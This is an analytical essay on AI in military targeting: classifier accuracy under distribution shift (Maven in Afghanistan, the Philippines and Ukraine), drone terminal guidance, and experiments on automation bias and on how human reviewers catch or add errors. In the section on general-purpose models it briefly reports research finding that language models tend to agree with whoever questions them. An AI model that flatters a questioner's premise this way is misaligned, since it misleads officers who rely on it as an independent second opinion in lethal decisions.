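A Space Force officer led the crew in the next run, which should have reduced the problem of airmen working outside their field. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports faster decisions but again gives no validity or error figures. Ohlund said in the article that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems suit the argument about generalists much better than those of 2025 did, but they are harder to score.

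### Out of the desert

Planning software can read a briefing about an unfamiliar place, but an image classifier has to recognise objects there from the examples it was trained on. Its accuracy can fall sharply when the objects look different from those examples. This problem, called distribution shift, affected the classifiers in the earlier laboratory tests and has repeatedly affected Maven.

Maven's first algorithm, for video from a small drone, was about 80% accurate after a week of combat trials in the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The training footage came mostly from that region. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine the models performed poorly on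 snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not distinguish destroyed tanks from working ones. Manson puts the initial detection rate there at 10% to 30%.

American staff then collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the models. Scores began to recover. Manson told The Wire China that this took time, which matters most in the opening days of a war. A single algorithm might also need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and there will be none of a new vehicle that an enemy has kept hidden.

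A smaller change can do similar damage. In 2021 Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. The program had been trained on images taken at a slant, each showing one missile. Given images taken from almost directly overhead and showing several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Defense One's headline gave 90% as the program's own estimate of its success rate, although people often cite that figure as its accuracy before the change. If the headline was right, the program lost most of its accuracy and its confidence scores gave operators no warning.

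In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. Manson has since said that Maven's developers struggled to test whether their algorithms were better than people, partly because they had no human baseline. The 84% figure may come from the corps's own tests and describe one group of analysts on one set of images. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate.

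The developers also complained, with some justification, that the comparison was unfair because software can search areas that no staff could cover. If 100 tanks were spread evenly across a region and analysts had time to examine a tenth of the images, they would find about 8 tanks at a detection rate of 84%. Software that examined every image would find 60 tanks at a rate of 60%, and 30 even at a rate of 30%. Whether this helps depends on the number of false alarms, since the same few analysts have to sort through them.

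The published figures leave gaps exactly where the argument needs numbers.

| Person or machine | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's models, from Afghanistan to the Philippines | About 70% | About 30% |
| Maven's models in Ukraine, before retraining | Not applicable | 10% to 30% |
| Air Force missile program | Not published | About 25% |
| Analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps | 84% | Not published |
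| Best planning tool, September 2025 | Not published | 97% of plans valid |
| Battle managers, September 2025 | Not published | 48% of plans valid |

The rows measure different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, and no row for people has both numbers. Analysts who learned on imagery of Iraqi desert presumably also did worse on imagery of Ukrainian snow, and in 1994 F-15 pilots mistook Black Hawks with unfamiliar fuel tanks for Hinds. People's accuracy probably falls less than a classifier's, because a person who has never seen a tank without a turret can still identify one from its hull and tracks. Nobody has published a measurement of this from the wars in which Maven has been used.

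People may be better than machines at noticing that conditions have changed. Probasco describes soldiers using Maven who saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. They caught the problem while the algorithm was still usable.

### The last few hundred metres

Drones in Ukraine are an example of how useful a machine can be when its task is very narrow. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera. Close to the target, jamming or a hill often breaks the radio link, and the drone misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it without the radio link.

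Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones used per hit falls from about 6.7 to 1.3.

This is a large improvement, and it comes from resistance to jamming. The pilot has already decided what the object is, and a processor inside the drone can keep guiding the drone towards it after a jammer cuts the pilot off. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the software recognises targets better than the pilot does. If the pilot has marked an ambulance by mistake, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

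Ukraine's long-range drones use machine vision in a similar way. A source quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that each aircraft carries satellite and terrain data and follows a preset flight plan, which lets it strike within metres of its target despite jamming. As with the F-16's ground-avoidance system, the terrain was mapped beforehand and does not move.

In automatic target recognition, the software has to identify the object, and the results are much worse. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. The military collected a great deal of imagery of Chinese ships, and by 2025 it could show its top officer an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The software was difficult to fit to different drones, and the algorithms arrived late. On a boat with a single camera,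 a drop of sea spray can disrupt the tracking.

Some planners would accept these errors at sea. Manson reports their argument that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so anything left in it could be treated as hostile. In the earlier formula, they hope *b*, the share of objects that are hostile, will be close to one, so that even a poor classifier would raise few false alarms. This assumption fails if a fishing crew never heard the warning or a friendly ship enters the zone.

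An enemy can also create a distribution shift on purpose. In 2024 Russian crews began to weld large metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. A Ukrainian soldier could suspect that a moving shed was a tank the first time he saw one, but a classifier might need 10,000 labelled examples to recognise it. After retraining, the classifier could check every later frame for sheds without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

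### Machines that are generalists too

Fitts and most of his successors were comparing people with machines built for one purpose. Large language models don't fit that description. The same model can summarise an intercepted message, explain how an infrared seeker works and draft an order. Manson told Bateman that the American military was using Anthropic's Claude with Maven in the Iran war. It did not find targets in imagery but sped up the work around them. (Palantir's Shyam Sankar has since said that the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's AI.)

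A targeting system can therefore contain both a narrow classifier and a general language model, which might make up for some of the classifier's weaknesses. If someone told the language model that the classifier was trained on desert images and that it was snowing, it could warn the operator to distrust the labels. It could also have information about what a satellite could offer, which Mucheberger lacked. The old claim that a machine's knowledge is limited to its own task no longer holds for the language model.

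The claim that people handle surprises better is harder to dismiss, partly because of how developers keep language models reliable. A standard way to prevent invented facts, which Breaking Defense mentions in its account of the September run, is to make the model base its answers on data that people have checked. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in that experiment. But a model that relies on the file it is given is poorly equipped to detect that the file is wrong, as the entry for the school at Minab was. Developers can let it consult other sources, but this creates more opportunities for error.

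Manson also mentions research in which language models tended to agree with whoever was questioning them. An officer who asks whether a building could be a barracks may get a good list of reasons why it could. People can also reinforce one another's beliefs, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they believed the aircraft was an F-14. A model that agrees too readily would add to an officer's knowledge, but it would be less useful as a second opinion because it would be less independent.

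None of this shows that a person would do better. An officer can trust a bad file too, and general models are improving quickly. The DASH results suggest that breadth of knowledge, at least, is no longer a safe reason to prefer a person. The remaining argument for generalists is that people may still be better at noticing when the available information doesn't fit the situation. That claim needs testing against current models rather than the classifiers of 2022.

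### The same unfamiliar cases

Researchers could test it by giving people and machines the same cases, some familiar to both and some to neither. Let *F* be a contestant's accuracy on familiar cases and *U* its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. With a share *u* of unfamiliar cases, its overall accuracy is

(1 − *u*)*F* + *uU*.

Suppose that a machine scores 95% on familiar cases and 60% on unfamiliar ones, while people score 80% and 65%. The people handle surprises better, which is consistent with the argument, but the machine makes fewer errors overall unless more than three-quarters of the cases are unfamiliar. If an error on an unfamiliar case does 20 times as much harm as one on a familiar case, the people do less harm once unfamiliar cases exceed about 13% of the total. If the machine scored 70% on unfamiliar cases instead of 60%, its accuracy would still drop more than the people's, but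 it would beat them on both kinds of case. Evidence that machines are brittle is therefore not enough to show that people should replace them.

The human teams should include specialists from every service the problems involve. The researchers should publish the average score of all the tools as well as the best score. The time developers spend preparing the documents should count toward the machine's time. Some files should contain an outdated map or a wrong entry, with evidence elsewhere that reveals the error.

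Work on such tests has started. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) offers a benchmark of 50 synthetic planning cases, but it uses no human planners and evaluates only simple programs that sample plans at random. The paper warns that its automatic scores might reward plans that an expert would reject. Simulation could help with the scoring. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes an Army project to let commanders explore courses of action during live operations, which would allow judges to see how a plan plays out as well as how it reads. But a simulator, like a briefing, contains only what its designers thought of.

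Researchers should also repeat the test after a day and after a week, giving officers time to study their mistakes and engineers time to retrain the software. Maven's record in Ukraine suggests that a machine could do very badly on the first day and much better later. An army expecting a long war could accept a poor start if people made up for the machine's errors until it improved, but an air force planning to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours would need to know its first-day score.

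## Whether a human check catches the machine's errors

A human check removes some of a machine's errors but adds others, because a reviewer can reject a correct answer. Policies that require human review are based on the expectation that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes, and an air force whose software does badly on the first day would normally expect its officers to do so.

### When review helps

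Suppose that a machine errs with probability *p*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, but also overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. If every question has only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one always gives the right one, the machine and the reviewer together err at a rate of

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The left-hand term counts machine errors that get past the reviewer, and the right-hand term counts errors that the reviewer introduces.

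A reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors and overturns one correct answer in 20 can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate only to 9.5%. If it is wrong 3% of the time, like the best planning tool in the Air Force's September 2025 run, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 6.4%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn.

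Review reduces errors only if the reviewer removes more of them, *pd*, than he or she adds, (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranging gives the condition

*p* > *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*).

The threshold for this reviewer is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. With the machine that errs 3% of the time, a reviewer who still caught half the errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1.5% of the correct answers to be useful.

If an officer ignores the machine and always follows his or her own judgement, which is wrong with probability *q*, then *d* is 1 − *q*, *f* is *q*, and the formula reduces to *q*. The officer and machine together are then exactly as accurate as the officer alone, however good the machine is.

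These calculations count every error equally, which an armed force should not do. Out of 1,000 strikes recommended by the machine with the 3% error rate, the same reviewer would stop 15 wrong ones and about 49 right ones. Review would be worth having if a wrong strike did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as losing a genuine target.

### Forty students with an aid

The standard laboratory evidence comes from the experiment Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, in which students overestimated how often their aid failed. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation, steering continuously with a joystick while watching their gauges and map. Forty of them had the aid, which announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told those 40 that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

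The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those 6, while students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave wrong instructions on 6 other events, and students followed 65% of them, as Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported. But the averages in Skitka's report to NASA show that students with the aid still did better overall.

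| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These averages are enough to estimate both of the reviewer's rates. The students caught 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, so *d* was about 0.47. They went wrong on 5 of the 88 events where the aid was right, so *f* was about 0.06. Both rates are very close to those of the imaginary reviewer above. The aid alone would have scored 88, and the students' checking hardly changed that because they introduced nearly as many errors as they caught.

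Professional pilots were no more careful in a related experiment. On simulated flights, the warning display showed a false message about an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet almost all of them relied on the message and shut the engine down. Afterwards, the pilots wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

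### Reliable aids and careless reviewers

A more accurate machine may make its reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because someone who has checked 200 correct answers in a row has good evidence that checking is a waste of time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch an error when they have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift.

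Such trust can build up quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46%.

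More automation bias does not necessarily mean more errors, though. Suppose a software company cuts its program's error rate from 10% to 1%, and reviewers become lazy and catch a fifth of the errors instead of half. The share of wrong answers that get through still falls from 5% to 0.8%. But if the error rate falls only to 6% and reviewers stop checking, the share that get through rises to 6%. Total errors, including correct answers that reviewers reject, would still fall from 9.5% to 6%, because reviewers who approve everything never reject a correct answer. But if every approval leads to a strike, more strikes would hit the wrong target.

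The danger is greatest when conditions change after reviewers have learned to trust the program. If snow raises its error rate from 1% to 40% and reviewers still catch only a fifth of the errors, 32% of its answers will be wrong but approved.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Until recently, almost all of these experiments involved students, pilots or doctors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested a military task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a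 "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving the algorithm's advice, compared with a peak of 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

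However, a participant who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake, so these rates measure influence, not automation bias. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance. But the advice was no better than chance, because the researchers made it right or wrong at random, and a participant who had worked this out would have ignored it.

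### West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to wrong advice from the AI, and as algorithm aversion when someone did not follow its correct advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves.

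| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated bias when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI's advice (3.9% against 9.0%). Both figures understate the danger, because they include trials in which the advice was correct and automation bias could not occur. The last row excludes those trials, and the gap between the groups stays about the same.

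The aversion figures look much less reliable. The paper describes the 516 trials behind them as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is too many. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and about 44% of trials came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier ones did. Random advice on a question with two answers should contradict a participant about half the time, or on some 260 trials. The 516 therefore seem to include trials on which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the 229 cases of "aversion" were cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than bias should probably carry little weight.

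The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. They got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and had a much stronger background in AI. But neither of these predicted who would follow wrong advice in the researchers' statistical comparison of the groups. The difference may be due to military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the two surveys. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

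One result does look like calibrated reliance. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (In fact the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.)

The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The results therefore could not show whether the AI's silence made them less alert. In the 1999 experiment, silence had raised the share of missed events from 3% to 41%.

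### Strikes recommended by software

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They reconstructed the interface of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

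*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not simply defer to a machine. But being slower to approve a strike is a mistake only if the strike is justified. An officer who demands more evidence from software before approving a strike that would kill many bystanders may be weighing the harms sensibly. By the earlier arithmetic, a high *f* is easy to defend when a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal. To show that aversion causes errors, researchers would need to know which strikes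 were justified.

### Rifles, cameras and labels

Australian researchers defined the right answer in advance in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues). Playing the gunner of a remote weapon, 81 officer cadets each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, someone carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of a computer-vision program, and these labels could be right or wrong.

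The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong, but the object in the person's hands made a large one. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, the estimates for the sharper version of one scene imply that cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% when it was a camera. Cadets therefore made many errors that a correct label could have prevented, but there is no sign that it did. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points.

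Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have discounted the labels because the briefing warned that they could be inaccurate. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in the 1999 study received a similar one and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Those students were also steering an aircraft and watching several gauges, while the cadets had only one person on one screen to look at. People who have time to look for themselves may trust their own eyes, as Dzindolet's students did when they bet on their own answers over those of a better detector.

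### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47 at the highest toll. International regulation raised trust.

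"I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one officer wrote. Such answers contradict the idea that officers embrace AI uncritically, but they do not show how often an officer would catch an error. The pilots who shut down a working engine did so despite having sensible views about warning messages. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

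### Pairs against the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 civilian experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

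The overall average combines two opposite results. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI pairs did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The review formula predicts much the same pattern, because a competent person can catch many of a weak machine's errors, but a strong machine's answers are mostly correct and changing those introduces errors. Pairs also tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and to gain in creating content. Identifying a target is a decision task, while drafting a plan is closer to creating content, so people may add more to planning.

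According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis showed no overall advantage or disadvantage when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds the disadvantage again, and somewhat larger. Pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 measured effects, but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35 in the 171 effects that also covered the AI alone. Results varied enormously between studies, and chance explained little of the variation.

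Comparing a human-machine pair with whichever of the two does better alone is a harsh test. If the two are equally good, luck will make one look better in any given experiment, and the pair then has to beat that lucky score. Commanders also may not know in advance which is better, particularly in a new war, so a pair that is never the best but seldom terrible could still be a reasonable choice.

*Confirmation bias* mentions a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, with examples unlike the AI's training data. Many people would expect the teams to be most useful in such unfamiliar cases. The study tested AI systems from 2021, but the result is a bad sign for any army that counts on reviewers to make up for distribution shift.

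### Why experiments and incidents disagree

In most of the military experiments, people resisted a machine's advice, while the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and press accounts of Lavender and Minab suggest that people accepted it too readily. Several differences between a survey and a war could explain the difference in results.

The most obvious difference between the West Point survey and real targeting is volume. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each participant judged ten aircraft. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year with software that could produce 50 a day. If 5% of targets were wrong and approved in both cases, the traditional process would lead to 5 wrong attacks a year and the software to more than 900, even if the reviewers were equally careful. They would probably be less careful with the software, because one officer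 could spend two working days on each target at the old rate but less than ten minutes at the new one.

Volume also changes what reviewers see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The software has already selected the options the commander will consider, and the commander cannot choose an alternative that was never shown. An experiment that presents one aircraft at a time cannot detect this problem.

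It also matters whether people see the machine's answer before forming their own. In both aircraft experiments, people settled on an answer before they received advice, and may have been reluctant to abandon it. Dzindolet's students relied on the detector more when they saw its answer first, and in Maven the yellow box is on the screen from the start. Participants in the aircraft experiments could also examine the aircraft themselves, whereas an officer who receives a name or a set of coordinates may have nothing to examine except the file that produced it.

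Military personnel also follow orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, any resulting error comes from the organisation and not from automation bias in the operator. Patriot crews worked under guidance that made automatic fire the default. In War on the Rocks, Talbert makes the related complaint that human judgement is increasingly treated as a bottleneck to remove when operational pressure is high. Volunteers in a survey have no commander pressing them to work faster.

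Workload is probably part of the reason people miss a machine's errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which medical students missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on false alerts. To the researchers' surprise, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made this worse.

The incidents are also a biased sample. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may destroy a school and prompt an inquiry, but usually nothing happens and no one investigates when an officer rejects a correct one. Even the known cases are hard to classify. Crootof uses the *Vincennes* as an example of automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, which fits the inquiry's evidence better.

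In the laboratory, people rely too much on a machine when they are busy, as the students were, or have just seen it get everything right, as the radiologists had. Those conditions are much closer to a targeting cell in the first days of a war than a 12-minute survey is. The aversion to the machine that soldiers show in experiments should therefore give commanders little reassurance.

### Training and explanation

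Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students who performed the flight task alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not change how often students followed wrong instructions or missed unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either, and ordering students to verify the instructions had no reliable effect. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but this teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

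This makes some sense, because a forewarned person has something specific to doubt when the aid gives a wrong instruction, but has no cue when it misses an event. It also suggests that a second approver and a written duty to check, which an armed force might well adopt, could achieve very little by themselves.

Experiencing a system's errors may teach people more than being warned about them. According to *Check the box!*, people who encountered errors during training checked the system's output more often when they used it later. A commander could easily arrange this by putting wrong labels into exercises. Too many might teach officers to reject good advice, so the proportion would need to be chosen carefully.

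A little education about AI could worsen automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. If that difference reflects what they had learned, a half-day introduction might move an officer from suspicion to overconfidence. However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course.

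Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to act on software's recommendations. In the formula, this probably lowers *f*, the share of correct answers they reject. Whether it raises *d* depends on what the explanation contains. If software had justified striking the Minab school by showing its entry in the official database, the reviewer would have had more reason to approve the strike but would have been no more likely to notice the error. A satellite image from the previous week would have been a better explanation, because it could have contradicted the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they prompt users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

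Armed forces could also have people focus their checks on the cases where the machine is less confident. Suppose a machine reports high confidence in 90% of cases and is wrong in 1% of them, but is wrong in 21% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 3%. If the earlier reviewer checks every case, the overall error rate rises to 6.4%. If the reviewer checks only the low-confidence cases, it falls to about 2.3%. But this works only if the machine's confidence is well calibrated. If a classifier mislabeled everything in snow with high confidence, no person would review those errors. Many people would also object to letting any strike go ahead without human approval, whatever the error rate.

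### Counting the rejections

To know whether its reviewers help, an armed force would have to measure *p*, *d* and *f* in its own operations. Medicine has some figures of this kind. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, so they caught about three-quarters of those errors, a larger share than the radiologists caught in the laboratory.

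Investigating strikes that went wrong would not be enough to show whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose that 1.6% of approved strikes hit the wrong target. That could happen if the software is wrong 3% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors but also block one correct strike in 20. It could also happen if the software is wrong 1.6% of the time and reviewers approve everything. To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to follow up a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers rejected and find out which were correct. This would be difficult because the target may have moved by then and there would be no strike site to examine.

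Estimating *d* to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong recommendations. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, staff would have to examine some 3,200 recommendations to find that many, which is manageable in a large campaign. They could collect errors faster by inserting known ones into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them. They could then compare how well reviewers do in the first hour of a shift and the tenth, with a short queue and a long one, and when they record their own judgement before or after seeing the machine's answer. Staff should also log how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened any source besides the one behind the recommendation.

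Errors of omission need a separate search, because reviewers see only what the software has flagged. A second team would have to examine a random sample of the images it did not flag, without knowing what it had concluded, and count the launchers and ambulances it had missed.
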